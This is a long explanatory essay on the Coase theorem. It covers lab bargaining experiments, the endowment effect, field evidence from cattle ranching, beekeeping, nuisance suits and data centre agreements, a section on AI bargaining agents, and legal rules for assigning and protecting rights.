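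Harrison and McKee instead changed the stakes and the training. When the gain from agreeing rose from $1 to $2, generous splits fell from 9 of 15 to 1 of 9. The samples are tiny, but the results fit a 2003 review by Peter Bohm, who found that small rewards led people to the fair outcome and larger rewards to the efficient one.

They also ran the comparison that the 1982 experiment lacked. Kaneda (2010), in *Experiment for Positive Externalities*, sets out their three versions:

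- **No property rights.** Nobody was the controller and side payments were banned. None of 12 decisions reached the largest total.
- **One controller, with side payments.** The best number won in 15 of 17 decisions, or 88 per cent.
- **Joint rights, with side payments.** The two had to agree on a number, and if they failed they received nothing or a random payoff. They chose the best number in 33 of 34 decisions, which is the 97 per cent that writers on the Coase theorem often quote.

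Some students practised under joint rights, where they had to bargain for their share, before becoming sole controllers. In 13 of 17 bargains, these controllers took at least as much as they could have got alone.

Harrison and McKee credited the single controller for the improvement over the first version. Kaneda points out that joint rights, with no controller, did just as well, so the ability to pay each other is the better explanation. Kaneda's own experiment concerned a helpful spillover, in which one person could pay for research that benefited both. Pairs reached the largest total in all 16 decisions and split the gains equally, either at once or by taking turns. But the task was easier than most because paying for the research was worthwhile even for someone acting alone.

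When Jason Shogren had people bargain over uncertain payoffs in 1992, controllers were generous again. According to Kaneda, 87 per cent of the agreements were efficient and 85 per cent split the reward equally, while only about 7 per cent gave the controller as much as the controller could have got by acting alone. The experiments therefore support Coase's prediction that people will choose the efficient outcome more strongly than they support the usual account of how people divide the money. Controllers often gained much less from their right than that account predicts, at least when only a few dollars were at stake.

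McAdams sees fairness as a danger to Coase's argument, because the same sense of fairness that makes a controller share could also make a neighbour refuse to pay a polluter to stop, however good the deal.

### Secrets, crowds and deadlines

Hiding the payoffs barely affected Hoffman and Spitzer's pairs. The students could tell each other what their lists showed, and most of them evidently told enough of the truth to reach an efficient bargain. In McKelvey and Page's experiment on private information, however, bargains were less efficient than with full information, a substantial number of talks broke down, and outcomes were biased towards the starting point, as their theory predicts.

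Private information also does more to prevent efficient bargains when people negotiate over several things at once. Stewart Schwab had students negotiate 108 labour contracts in 1988, covering wages, holidays, noise and the firm's right to move work elsewhere. They could talk about their preferences but not show their score sheets. Only 20 per cent of the contracts captured every available gain. All of them dealt with noise efficiently, 65 per cent had the efficient clause on moving work, and 31 per cent had enough holiday. Schwab also varied which side the law favoured if the contract did not mention moving work. This made no significant difference to efficiency, though each side got a better contract overall when the law favoured it. The students bargained for course grades instead of cash, which may have made them less careful.

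Prante, Berrens and Thacher (2007), in *Evaluating coasean bargaining experiments with meta-analysis*, pooled the results of experiments like these. Efficient bargains were more likely when bargaining had no time limit or explicit cost and everyone knew all the payoffs. Deryugina and colleagues report that meeting face to face also helped. That fits a warning McAdams takes from the economist Alvin Roth, that anonymous bargainers in experiments often fail to agree even when both can see that they would gain from a deal.

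Larger groups did surprisingly well. In 1986 Hoffman and Spitzer tested groups of up to twenty people, and 93 per cent of 445 decisions were efficient, rising to 98 per cent in groups of ten and twenty. These results seem at odds with the oil companies' failures to agree, but Hoffman and Spitzer had already brought everybody into one room to settle one question, whereas people in Hong and Lim's less successful groups could choose whether to join.

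Bargaining can also fail because each side honestly believes it is in the right. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the testimony from a real accident case and asked them to settle it. If they failed, both paid legal costs and had to accept a judge's award that they had not known while bargaining. Of the pairs who learned their sides only after reading the testimony, 94 per cent settled, compared with 72 per cent of those who knew beforehand. The second group had read the same testimony with a side to support. A musician and a neighbour in a dispute over noise also know their sides from the start.

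McAdams objects more broadly that all these experiments start too late, because the organisers had already paid people to come, sat them down together and invited them to make a deal. Outside the lab, somebody who lives beside a noisy dog kennel may never think of offering the owner money, and an owner who wants a high price may pretend not to be interested in talking.

### The mugs

Most of these experiments had people bargain over money, and ten dollars is worth the same no matter who starts with it. But people may value a right to quiet more just because they already have it. Deryugina and colleagues note that the Coase theorem assumes, among other things, that there is no such endowment effect.

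The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economists Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler tested whether people trade efficiently in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (1990). They gave coffee mugs, which sold for about $6 in the campus shop, to 22 of 44 students at Cornell University. Owners wrote down the prices at which they would sell, and the other students wrote down the prices at which they would buy. Because the mugs were assigned by chance, about half should have gone to students who valued them less than the typical student did, so about 11 should have changed hands. In four rounds, students traded 4, 1, 2 and 2 mugs. The median owner wanted $5.25 to sell, while the median buyer would pay between $2.25 and $2.75.

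The same students had first traded tokens that the experimenters would redeem for set amounts of cash. Almost exactly the predicted number of tokens changed hands, so the students understood the market and could trade in it easily. A further experiment ruled out wealth as the explanation by adding "choosers", who had no mug but could choose at each price between a mug and the money. Choosers and sellers faced the same decision, to go home with a mug or with cash, but the median seller wanted $7.12 and the median chooser $3.12, close to the $2.87 that buyers would pay.

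Suppose the musician would pay 15 for an evening of playing and the neighbour would pay 10 for an evening of quiet, but each would want twice that amount to give the evening up.

| Who holds the right | Highest offer | Lowest price the holder accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | 15 | 20 | Quiet |
| Musician | 10 | 30 | Music |

Without the doubling, there would be music whoever held the right, because 15 is more than 10. With it, no deal is possible, so the law determines whether there is music, even though both people know everything and talking is free. If the amounts each would pay were independent and equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, the doubling would reduce how often the right changes hands from half the time to a quarter. The doubling also makes it unclear which outcome is efficient, since the evening is worth more to whoever holds the right to it.

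Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler challenged the mug result in 2005. They thought that people asked to name a price fall back on the habits of haggling, in which sellers start high and buyers start low. They trained their subjects in the procedure, gave them paid practice and kept their answers anonymous, and the gap between selling and buying prices for mugs vanished. Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden repeated the experiment in 2011. They also found no gap for mugs, but they did find one for the lottery tickets used in the practice rounds. Misunderstanding alone does not seem to explain the effect.

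Trading experience also affects people's willingness to trade. In a study published in 2003, John List gave visitors to a sports-card fair one of two collectables of similar value and let them swap it for the other. About half should have wanted to swap. Nearly half of the professional dealers did, but fewer than a quarter of the other visitors did. One explanation, from Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, is that people feel a loss only when they end up with less than they expected, so dealers don't feel one when they give up an item they expected to sell. Experiments that directly varied people's expectations have had mixed results.

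The gap may not block a deal if there is enough to gain. In 1987, Don Coursey, Hoffman and Spitzer had pairs bargain over tasting a bitter liquid. B would earn $20 if A held the liquid in the mouth for 20 seconds, and nothing otherwise. When A had the right to refuse, 16 of 18 pairs agreed that A would taste it. When B had control, B chose the tasting in all 22 cases, but that took no bargaining. An earlier experiment had found that avoiding the taste was worth about $4 on average, so B could have paid even an A who wanted three times that.

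On this evidence, the endowment effect should affect firms less than households. A company that trades emission permits resembles List's dealers. Someone who has lived in a quiet flat for twenty years has never sold an evening of quiet and does not expect to, so they are more likely to turn down an offer that a newcomer would have accepted.

### Software that bargains

In December 2025, about seventy people let AI agents built on Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, buy and sell their belongings for a week. The agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) describe this trial in *Who Should Know What?* and then examine how much such agents should know about each other. They tested ten language models on ordinary trades rather than spillovers, telling each model to maximise its own gains. The agents swapped resources, haggled over the price of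 one item or bid in an auction, and each kept what it had if they failed to agree.

More information often reduced the gains. In the swaps, agents running GPT-6 Sol achieved 98 per cent of the possible gains when they knew only how the other side ranked the goods, and 91 per cent when they knew the exact values. Agents running Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 72 to 86 per cent. In the auctions, knowing the exact values led sellers to ask for more, whichever model they ran, and many worthwhile trades fell through. With Claude Opus 5.5, the share of possible gains achieved fell from 95 to 64 per cent.

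Bargaining over one item is the task most like buying permission for a concert. When GPT-5.1 agents could exchange four messages in all, they reached agreement 70 per cent of the time if they knew only whether a deal was possible, and 93 per cent if they knew both sides' values. The extra agreements divided the gains unequally. With one offer and one reply, sellers who moved first took 97 per cent of the gain under full information. By contrast, Hoffman and Spitzer's students, who had a right to most of the money, often gave half of it away. Several other models divided the gains more evenly when they could exchange six messages.

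Bargainers can even benefit from not knowing the other side's limit. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of buying and selling agents, the side without this information usually finished ahead. It opened with a demand beyond the other's limit in 66 to 71 per cent of trials, compared with 5 to 7 per cent when it knew the limit, and its later concessions were too small to erase its lead. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, did not show this pattern.

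Erdogan and colleagues also tried a mediator that knew both sides' exact values and proposed the swap with the largest total gain, which each agent could refuse. The results were close to the best possible. In the same markets, agents negotiating directly had done worse with exact values than with rankings. However, the experimenters gave the mediator the true values, which real neighbours have reason to hide.

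## Do real neighbours bargain over spillovers?

Coase's rancher and farmer both know who is liable for trampled crops, and bargain on that basis. In the early 1980s the legal scholar Robert Ellickson looked for people like them in Shasta County, in northern California, where cattle often stray and the law on who pays for the damage differs from one district to the next. *Of Coase and Cattle* (Ellickson, 1986) draws on 73 interviews with landowners, officials, judges, lawyers and insurers.

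### Cattle in Shasta County

Most of the county is "open range", where a rancher generally owes nothing if cattle wander onto unfenced land. Since 1945 the county's elected supervisors have been able to close parts of the range, and they have done so dozens of times. Ranchers in a closed area are liable for whatever their animals damage. If Coase was right, closing the range should change who pays for a fence but not whether it gets built.

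The fences were indeed no different, but not because neighbours had bargained. Most people thought owners should keep their animals off other people's land, in open and closed range alike. Learning and enforcing the law would have cost more than the lost grass was worth, so neighbours settled matters without it. Ellickson met nobody who knew all the rules, and in some respects the lawyers and insurance adjusters knew less than the ranchers. He concluded the law made no difference because transaction costs were high, whereas Coase's example reaches the same result by assuming there are none.

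A rancher who finds a stray cow usually phones its owner, who apologises and comes to fetch it. If fetching it is too much trouble, the rancher may feed the animal for months, at a cost of up to $100, and ask for nothing. Not claiming saves both ranchers money when damage runs both ways. Suppose two herds each eat 50 worth of the other rancher's grass in a year, and pressing a claim costs 20. If both ranchers claim, the two payments cancel and each ends up 70 worse off, compared with 50 if neither claims.

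If people ignored every loss, nobody would have a reason to mend a fence, so they also keep rough track of who owes whom. Help with fences or water can make up for damage by cattle. One man lost hay worth $300 to $500 to a neighbour's herd and turned down replacement hay, partly because he preferred to have that neighbour in his debt. People who let their debts grow too large face gossip, and then rougher treatment. Six landowners told Ellickson that they had threatened to kill animals that came back, and one rancher said he had castrated a trespassing bull.

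Neighbours rarely pay each other for damage. If your goat eats the neighbour's tomatoes, Ellickson explains, the neighbourly thing is to help replant them, because offering cash would be too cold. In most years nobody in the county sued over stray cattle.

These customs depend on people expecting to deal with one another for years, about many things. They worked badly on a rancher Ellickson calls Frank Ellis, who let his herds roam and did not care what the neighbours said. One neighbour kept three of his cattle for three months, billed him for their feed and then sued, and Ellis's insurer paid $400. Residents also petitioned the supervisors to close the range near Ellis's ranch, without success. Tenants on short leases have less reason than old ranching families to worry about gossip, so the findings from Shasta County may not apply well to a block of flats.

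### Bees and apple trees

Bees feed on apple blossom and pollinate the trees. *The Fable of the Bees Revisited* recounts that the economists James Meade, in 1952, and Francis Bator, in 1958, assumed that growers and beekeepers do no business with each other and concluded that the market would provide too little of these benefits.

In 1973 the economist Steven Cheung surveyed growers and beekeepers in Washington State and found that they routinely made contracts with each other. Who pays depends on the crop. Apple blossom yields little honey, so growers pay beekeepers to bring hives, whereas mint yields plenty, so beekeepers pay farmers for access to the fields.

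Suppose placing a hive for the season costs a beekeeper 20. If the hive makes honey worth 4 in an orchard, the grower must pay at least 16 to get it, and will do so if the pollination is worth more than that. If it makes honey worth 26 in a field of mint, the beekeeper can pay the farmer up to 6. Either way, the beekeeper places the hive whenever its honey and pollination together are worth more than 20, as a single owner of the bees and the land would.

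These contracts work because a beekeeper can load the hives back onto a truck if a grower won't pay. But they leave out a spillover between growers. Econlib points out that apple orchards average a little over 50 acres and that bees may fly a mile or more, so a grower could hire no hives and rely on the neighbours' bees. Cheung found that, by custom, growers were supposed to use as many hives per acre as the similar orchards around them. Anyone who used fewer could expect some inconvenience and a reputation as a bad neighbour. Beekeepers and growers therefore used prices with each other, but among themselves the growers relied on something closer to the customs of Shasta County.

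### After the judgment

Coase supposed that whoever lost a case like the doctor's against the confectioner could still buy the right from the winner. *The Empirical Accuracy and Judicial Use of the Coase Theorem (Vel Non)* revisits a test of this that Farnsworth published in 1999. He asked the lawyers in twenty American nuisance cases, which are lawsuits over interference with a neighbour's use of land, what happened after the court gave one side the right. Nobody made a deal in any of the cases, and usually nobody tried. None of the lawyers thought that the opposite ruling would have led to a deal.

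*Post-Judgment Bargaining* (Shmueli, 2015) sets out Farnsworth's reasons. The two sides were often bitter, and the lawsuit may have made them more so. Many felt nobody could put a price on the right in dispute. Some called an offer of money a "bribe", because it meant paying for something they believed was already theirs. Farnsworth compares this to paying noisy people in a cinema to be quiet, which would suggest they were entitled to make noise.

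Bitterness raises the price the winner asks and lowers the price the loser offers. Suppose a right is worth 100 to the winner and 150 to the loser. If bitterness adds 40 to the asking price and takes 40 off the offer, the winner asks for 140 and the loser offers 110, so they don't trade and miss a gain of 50.

Twenty cases are a small sample, and people who fight all the way to a judgment are probably more stubborn than most. The courts may also have given each right to the side that valued it more, leaving nothing to trade, but then the opposite rulings would have created room for a deal, and the lawyers did not expect one there either. The lawyers were only guessing, though, and Farnsworth thinks that companies with more at stake may well bargain more often. Judges do not seem to count on such deals. Of the 70 he surveyed, three could state the Coase theorem accurately, and none thought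 it had ever influenced a decision.

Hostility doesn't always prevent a deal. Under Jewish religious law, a woman cannot end her marriage if her husband refuses to give her a divorce document called a get. Shmueli describes wives who sue such husbands for damages in a civil court and then give up the money in exchange for the divorce. These couples dislike each other as much as feuding neighbours do, but they may be readier to bargain because the wife urgently needs something only her husband can give, and he now owes her money he would rather not pay. Someone who has lost a nuisance case, by contrast, can put up with the noise or move.

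### Does it matter who starts with the right?

If people bargain as Coase described, the outcome should not depend on who had the right at the start. Farnsworth mentions a test by the law professor John Donohue, who studied an Illinois scheme that paid $500 when an unemployed person found a job and kept it for four months. The money went to the worker in one randomly chosen group and to the employer in another. The worker and employer could have agreed to share it in either case, but people claimed the bonus far more often when it belonged to the worker.

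Bleakley and Ferrie (2014), in *Land Openings on the Georgia Frontier and the Coase Theorem*, studied two centuries of farming in Georgia, which opened its frontier to settlers in waves. Surveyors divided each area into a grid before settlement, and plot sizes changed from one wave to the next. Farmers on either side of a boundary between two waves therefore had similar land but started with plots of different sizes. If they could trade land freely and easily, their farms should soon have become the same size.

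Farm sizes followed the original plots almost one for one for 50 to 80 years, and the effect took about 150 years to disappear. Bleakley and Ferrie estimate that the poor fit between plots and farming reduced land values in the area by about 20 per cent in the late nineteenth century. A farmer who wants to expand usually needs the plot next door, and only one person can sell it, so buying land can be as awkward as paying a neighbour to be quiet.

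A study of Palm Springs, California, had a more encouraging result. The US government had assigned alternating blocks of land there to the Agua Caliente tribe and to a non-Indian landowner. Federal restrictions made the tribe's land hard to sell, lease or mortgage, and hardly anyone built houses on it. Turtle Talk's *Randall Akee on Checkerboarding and Coase* reports that after the government relaxed the restrictions in 1959, the tribe's blocks caught up with the neighbouring ones in number of homes and property value. In both places the first allocation mattered as long as something obstructed trade, and in Palm Springs the obstacle was a law that the government could change.

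### Deals that somebody organised

Many of the most important spillovers affect large groups, which face the same free riding that kept the ten neighbours from buying out the organiser. Deryugina and colleagues collected a number of deals that large groups did reach, and in most of the substantial ones a single body acted for the group.

| Place | Harm | Whose side the law was on | Who paid | Who organised the many |
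|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vittel, France | Nitrate from farms | The farmers | The mineral-water company | The company |
| Cheshire, Ohio | Ash from a power plant | Probably the residents | The power company | The company, and the residents' lawyers |
| The Rhine | Salt from a French mine | Unclear, because it crossed borders | Four countries | Their governments |
| Santa Maria, California | Smell from a feedlot | In effect, the feedlot | Nearby residents | The city council |

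Fertiliser from farms was seeping into the spring that supplied Vittel's mineral water. The nitrate was within legal limits for farm run-off but threatened the brand and its right to call the water "mineral". The company, now part of Nestlé, bought some of the farms and signed long-term contracts with 26 farmers. Each received an initial payment, an annual fee, help with labour, technical advice and the use of company land for grazing. In return, they kept nitrogen fertiliser to a minimum.

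Vittel's deal went ahead even though some farmers never signed, because each contract made its water cleaner. The late-night event needed every neighbour's consent, so any one of them could block it. Each farmer who signed with Vittel also weakened the bargaining position of those still holding out. An attempt to organise the farmers into a union failed because some preferred to act alone. Vittel therefore solved the problem of bargaining with many neighbours, but as the only buyer it may have bought less restraint than would have been best, to keep the price down.

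In 2002 American Electric Power bought all 90 houses in the village of Cheshire, beside its Gavin power plant, and all 221 residents left. They had complained that fly ash was harming their health. The company paid well above the market price, after lawyers for the village had threatened to sue. Coase had pointed out that moving the victims may cost less than stopping the smoke, and the company evidently found it cheaper. But the company considered only the people it might have had to compensate, so it would not have counted ash or smoke that reached anyone farther away.

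From 1931 a French potash mine dumped chloride salts into the Rhine, which damaged farming and drinking water in the Netherlands. By the early 1970s the mine was responsible for 30 to 40 per cent of the river's chloride. No authority could tax all the countries involved, so in 1972 four governments agreed to compensate the mine for the profit it would lose by dumping less. France, which owned the mine, paid 30 per cent and the Netherlands 34 per cent. Germany and Switzerland, whose own companies also dumped salt, paid the rest and so avoided restricting those companies.

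The agreement took a long time and much quarrelling, and at one point the Netherlands recalled its ambassador from France. When the governments revised it in 1991, Switzerland's share fell from 6 to 3 per cent because its main source of salt, a soda factory, had closed. A quarter of the money went to purifying water in the Netherlands, which had become a cheaper way to deal with part of the problem. The polluting countries now paid 91 per cent, up from about two thirds. This is some evidence that payments can come to match the harm each party causes if the parties keep renegotiating, although here it took nearly twenty years.

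Agreements between countries can also fail completely. Finland, supported by Norway and Sweden, spent a decade trying to pay for cleaner smelters in north-western Russia. The effort failed, partly because nobody could rely on a contract there.

People who lived near a cattle feedlot in Santa Maria wanted the smell gone. The city council taxed them and used the money to pay the owner to close. This is almost the opposite of a Pigouvian tax, since the victims paid it. The tax worked because no household could leave the cost to its neighbours, but it also took money from any household that did not mind the smell.

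A group can sometimes raise the money without a tax. In 2016 the residents of a converted loft building in New York bought the air rights over the neighbouring plot for $11 million, to keep a developer from blocking their view. Owners on higher floors paid more. The residents could agree more easily than the neighbours of a feedlot would, because they already shared a building and could see who had paid.

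### Data centres and their neighbours

Americans are now bargaining in this way over data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services. The centres can be noisy and use a lot of water and electricity. Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* (2026) notes that there are few detailed federal rules. Some towns have turned to community benefits agreements, in which a developer promises money or other help in exchange for local support. *Bargaining with the Data Center* (2026), an essay by L. Lynne Kiesling for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that these agreements are Coasean bargains.

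A town that can refuse planning permission holds a right that the developer wants, and both may gain if the town sells it. They can agree on details that a national rule would miss, such as the noise reaching one street. The comparison with bargaining neighbours is weaker when the people who sign the agreement are not the people who will live with the harm.

Suppose a data centre is worth 100 to its developer, and the noise of its cooling fans does 3 of harm to each of the 40 nearest households. The developer offers the town 60, which lowers local taxes by 0.06 for each of 1,000 households. The council accepts because 960 households gain. But the noise does 120 of harm in total, so the developer and the households together lose 120 − 100 = 20.

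Suppose also that quieter fans would cost 30 and remove two thirds of the noise, for a net gain of 100 − 30 − 40 = 30. If the developer had to buy the consent of the 40 households, it would install the fans and pay the households at least 40 in total. In a deal with the council, it can leave the fans out, since most voters would rather have another 30 in cash than quieter fans.

The signatories may be a smaller group than a council. The AI Now Institute's *Considerations for Community Benefits Agreements* warns that a few members of a community can make concessions without the consent of the rest. The institute, which studies the social effects of AI, prefers legislation, partly because an agreement about one project does not apply to the next. The World Resources Institute's *Powering Progress* describes developers making rapid deals with local authorities in private. Pennsylvania's governor,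 Josh Shapiro, has responded by requiring local approval and enforceable commitments on power and water, and by barring state agencies from signing non-disclosure agreements that can hide a project's terms (Fortune, 2026).

Brookings' *Why community benefit agreements are necessary for data centers* (2026) supports the agreements if companies are open about them and residents have a say. Openness would help the 40 households to organise, but it would not stop the other 960 from outvoting them. A town also cannot sign an agreement on behalf of people elsewhere whose electricity bills rise because the centre uses so much power.

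It is hard to tell whether payments rise with the harm, because few of the contracts are public. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) began searching for signed agreements in early 2026, and its *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements* (2026) describes how difficult they were to find. Eight contracts are too few to show whether data centres that make more noise or use more water pay more.

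A single fixed payment can work if the deal also limits the spillover. The neighbour could pay the musician a lump sum of 18 because they had also agreed to limit the playing to three hours. An agreement with a developer can likewise use a fixed sum if it sets enforceable limits on noise and water use. Without such limits, the developer has paid for permission to build and has no further reason to be quiet. Some costs also appear only after the data centre opens, and *How Communities Are Bargaining With Big Tech Over Data Centers*, by two Wyoming resource economists in Issues in Science and Technology, asks who will pay for those.

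Residents may distrust offers of money. Wiseman, Baka and Spangler (2026), in *Renegotiating the Energy Transition*, report that people who live near new wind and solar projects are sceptical of companies' use of bargaining, including "good neighbor" payments. Their reaction resembles that of Farnsworth's litigants, who saw payment as a bribe.

### What successful deals can prove

Deryugina and colleagues argue that any deal people reach through voluntary bargaining must be a Pareto improvement, because each of them must prefer it to no deal. They add that nobody can observe how close the deal came to the best outcome. To measure this, a researcher would need to know what clean water was worth to Vittel and what restraint cost each farmer, and both sides had reasons to hide those figures. Nor can anyone observe what would have happened if the other side had held the right, which a full test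 of Coase's theorem requires.

Even the claim of improvement covers only the people who agreed, not the 40 households beside the data centre or a Santa Maria resident who voted against the tax. It also depends on what people expected to happen if they refused. The residents of Cheshire preferred the company's money to living beside the plant and perhaps going to court, but that does not mean they were better off than before the ash arrived.

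Bargaining in these cases also depended heavily on the law. Deryugina and colleagues found that, with one exception, polluters who paid seemed to be trying to avoid a court order. Victims mostly paid where no court would have helped them, because the harm crossed a border or was legal. Deryugina and colleagues therefore see bargaining as a complement to regulation, most useful where a tax is impossible or would be absurd, such as between two countries or two flats.

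Deals between two flats are also the least likely to be recorded. One of the three researchers once offered pears to neighbours who kept calling the police about a college band's practice, and a colleague offered brownies and money for the same reason. People pass on such stories because they enjoy telling them, but hardly anyone records the offers that neighbours refused or the cases where nobody thought to make one. A collection of successful bargains therefore cannot show how often bargaining fails.

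## Who should hold the right, and how should it be protected?

None of the losers in Farnsworth's twenty nuisance cases bought the right back from the winner, so each judge had in effect decided how people would use the land. Judges in such cases need a way to choose who holds the right, and they also have to decide whether the other side may override it by paying.

### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply?

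Suppose a drummer's practice does the neighbour 30 of harm. The drummer could prevent it by buying practice pads for 5, or the neighbour could soundproof the wall for 20. If the neighbour has the right to quiet, the drummer buys the pads. If the drummer has the right to make noise, the neighbour can pay the drummer to use pads, which saves 15 compared with soundproofing. If arranging that deal costs more than 15, the neighbour soundproofs the wall, and the pair spend 15 more than they would if the neighbour had the right to quiet.

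In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) argue that the burden should therefore fall on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. If a judge cannot tell who that is, they argue, the burden should fall on the side that could more easily correct a mistaken ruling by making a deal. Suppose a factory troubles 10,000 neighbours and could buy their consent fairly easily, while the neighbours would free ride on any fund to pay the factory to stop. The neighbours should then have the right, because a wrong decision in their favour is easier to undo.

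This test works well when one side should do all the avoiding. It is less useful for the musician and the neighbour, because three hours of music is best. Without a deal, an absolute right for the neighbour leads to no music and an absolute right for the musician leads to six hours, and the total is 0 in both cases.

### Consent or compensation

Calabresi and Melamed's main contribution was to separate the choice of who holds a right from the choice of how to protect it. Under a property rule, others may override the right only at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, they may override it without the holder's consent if they pay an amount that a court or another public body sets. Either side can hold the right, and either rule can protect it, so there are four possible rules for the music.

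| Rule | Hours without a deal | Musician's payoff | Neighbour's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musician needs the neighbour's consent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Musician may play but must pay for the harm | 3 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Musician may play freely | 6 | 36 | −36 | 0 |
| Neighbour may limit the music but must pay for the musician's loss | 3 | 36 | −18 | 18 |

Playing for h hours gives the musician a benefit of 12h − h² and does h² of harm to the neighbour. If the musician must pay for the harm, the musician keeps 12h − h² − h², which is highest at three hours. If the neighbour can limit the music but must compensate the musician for the lost benefit, the neighbour bears h² + (36 − 12h + h²), which is lowest at three hours. Each liability rule makes one person take both sides' losses into account, so the two reach the best outcome without bargaining.

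Legal scholars had overlooked the last rule in the table, and Calabresi and Melamed thought it could be the fairest. They imagine a factory that burns cheap coal beside a wealthy district, employs poor workers and sells mostly to poor customers. Banning the smoke or charging the factory for it might cost the workers their jobs. If the homeowners can instead make the factory burn cleaner coal but must pay the extra cost, they will do so only when clean air is worth that much to them, and the workers keep their jobs.

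Liability rules depend on a court's estimate of the harm. If the court counts only half the harm, the musician plays until 12 − 2h − h = 0, which is four hours, and the total falls from 18 to 16. If the court counts double the harm, the musician plays two hours and the total is also 16. In this example even a bad estimate does better than an absolute right without a deal, because any amount of music between zero and six hours gives a positive total, while an absolute right leads to one of those two extremes and a total of zero.

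A court's mistakes in estimating harm matter more when the choice is all or nothing. If a concert is worth 10 to the musician and causes 20 in harm, but the court would award only 8 in damages, the concert goes ahead and the musician and the person harmed are together 10 worse off. Calabresi and Melamed use the risk of such mistakes to explain why the law punishes thieves instead of charging them for what they take. A thief may be willing to pay the court's estimate of a car's value even though the owner values the car more.

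Kaplow and Shavell (1996), in *Property Rules Versus Liability Rules*, set out to explain why the law generally protects possessions with property rules but often uses liability rules for pollution and car accidents. Part of their answer is that a car owner who paid one would-be thief to leave the car alone would also have to pay every other possible taker, whereas the neighbour of a single factory has only one polluter to pay.

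Calabresi and Melamed also discuss inalienable rights, which the law forbids the holder to sell. Suppose the neighbour sells permission for three hours of music. The deal is worth 18 to the pair, but the music also does 27 of harm to other flats, so the building as a whole loses 9. The other flats could pay the neighbour to refuse, but each would prefer that the others pay. A charge of 27 on the sale would prevent it, and if such a charge would nearly always prevent these sales, a ban is simpler.

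Harm to others is only one reason to ban the sale of a right. People may be distressed when somebody sells a kidney, and no court can put a convincing price on that distress. They may also want protection from their own future temptations, or believe that children cannot judge their own interests. Calabresi and Melamed warn that such arguments can hide a wish to enrich a particular group. For example, a town that preserves open land in the name of the poor might also raise the value of its existing houses.

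### Cement and cattle

In *Boomer v Atlantic Cement Co* (1970), New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, allowed a polluter to pay for its harm when the usual remedy was an injunction, an order to stop. Seven landowners had complained about dirt, smoke and vibration from a cement plant near Albany. The company had invested over $45 million in the plant and employed more than 300 people. The trial court had put the permanent damage to the seven properties at $185,000. Under New York's existing rule, courts would stop a nuisance that did as little as $100 of damage a year, whatever the cost to the polluter. The judges ordered an injunction but said the company could have it lifted by paying for all past and future damage.

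An unconditional injunction would have let the landowners demand any sum up to the company's loss from closing, and any one of the seven could have refused to settle. The judges recognised that the threat of closure would put pressure on the company to pay, and they removed that threat by setting the price themselves.

Judge Jasen dissented, accusing the majority of "licensing a continuing wrong". He pointed out that once the company had paid, it would have no further incentive to reduce the dust. The musician example supports his point. If a court charged the musician a fixed sum equal to the harm from six hours of music, the musician would still play six hours. Damages lead to three hours only if they vary with the hours played. The majority expected the risk of such awards to encourage research into cleaner methods. That might work for companies not yet sued, but Atlantic Cement would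 gain from better controls only if they saved money or avoided new claims. The trial court had found that the plant already had the most modern dust controls, so removing the incentive probably made little immediate difference.

Jasen also noted that fine dust endangers public health. The payment covered only those who had sued, and the majority left the wider problem to public agencies.

Two years later an Arizona court made the victims' side pay. In 1959 the developer Del Webb bought about 20,000 acres of farmland west of Phoenix for a retirement town, Sun City. Collins reports in *Indemnification Of A Nuisance Defendant For Costs Incurred* that Webb paid $750 an acre when land on the edge of Phoenix cost about $2,000. Cattle feedlots had operated nearby since 1956. As Sun City spread south, Spur Industries expanded its feedlot from 35 acres to 114, and its cattle eventually produced over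 a million pounds of wet manure a day. Webb sued, claiming that the flies and smell had made more than 1,300 plots unfit to sell as home sites.

In *Spur Industries, Inc. v. Del E. Webb Development Co.* (1972), the Supreme Court of Arizona closed the feedlot to protect Sun City's residents but ordered Webb to pay a reasonable part of the cost of moving or shutting it down. This is the last rule in the table. Calabresi and Melamed, whose article appeared the following month, thought courts could rarely use it because judges would have to divide the bill among many neighbours, but in *Spur* the court had only one developer to charge.

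Making Webb pay also affects where developers build. Suppose moving a feedlot costs 5 million, and building far from any feedlot would cost the developer 3 million more than building beside this one. If the developer can have the feedlot closed for nothing, it will build there, and the two companies together will spend 2 million more than necessary. A developer who must pay for the move will choose the distant site instead.

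The court could instead have protected the feedlot because it was there first. Collins explains that most courts reject that as a fixed rule because somebody could open a foul-smelling business in empty country and burden the surrounding land for ever. The Arizona judges said that Spur would have had to bear the cost itself if it had set up on the outskirts of a growing city. Compensation can also be too generous. Spur finished expanding after Webb had begun building, and paying in full for the extra acres would reward feedlots for growing in the path of a town. Collins found the judgment unclear on whether Webb owed all of Spur's losses or only part of them.

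### Which rule makes bargaining easier?

Many scholars have held that property rules are best when negotiation is easy, because they require anyone who wants the right to talk to its owner. Ayres and Talley argued in *Solomonic Bargaining* (1995) that liability rules can lead to more and better deals when people hide how much they value something.

In the concert example, the cost to the neighbour and the value to the musician each lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the neighbour has the right to quiet, but the musician may hold the concert by paying her ½. If the concert would cost her 0.9, she might pay the musician not to hold it. If it would cost her 0.1, she might sell permission for less than ½. Her proposal therefore shows whether her cost is above or below ½. A liability rule in effect divides the right between the two, as the coin toss did, and for the same reason it weakens her motive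 to exaggerate her cost.

Even without talks, the musician holds the concert when it is worth more than ½, and the average gain is 0.125, compared with 0 under a property rule. Perfect bargaining would still need an outside subsidy, but the amount required falls from 1/6 to 1/24.

For this purpose, Ayres and Talley prefer fixed damages to damages that match each owner's actual loss. A neighbour who knows that a court will repay exactly what she loses has little reason to negotiate, because she comes out even whether or not the concert happens. Ayres and Talley do not favour vague rights, however. A coin toss with known odds leaves both sides equally uncertain, whereas in many real disputes they disagree about who holds the right. Deryugina and colleagues identify that disagreement as a major reason people go to court instead of striking a deal.

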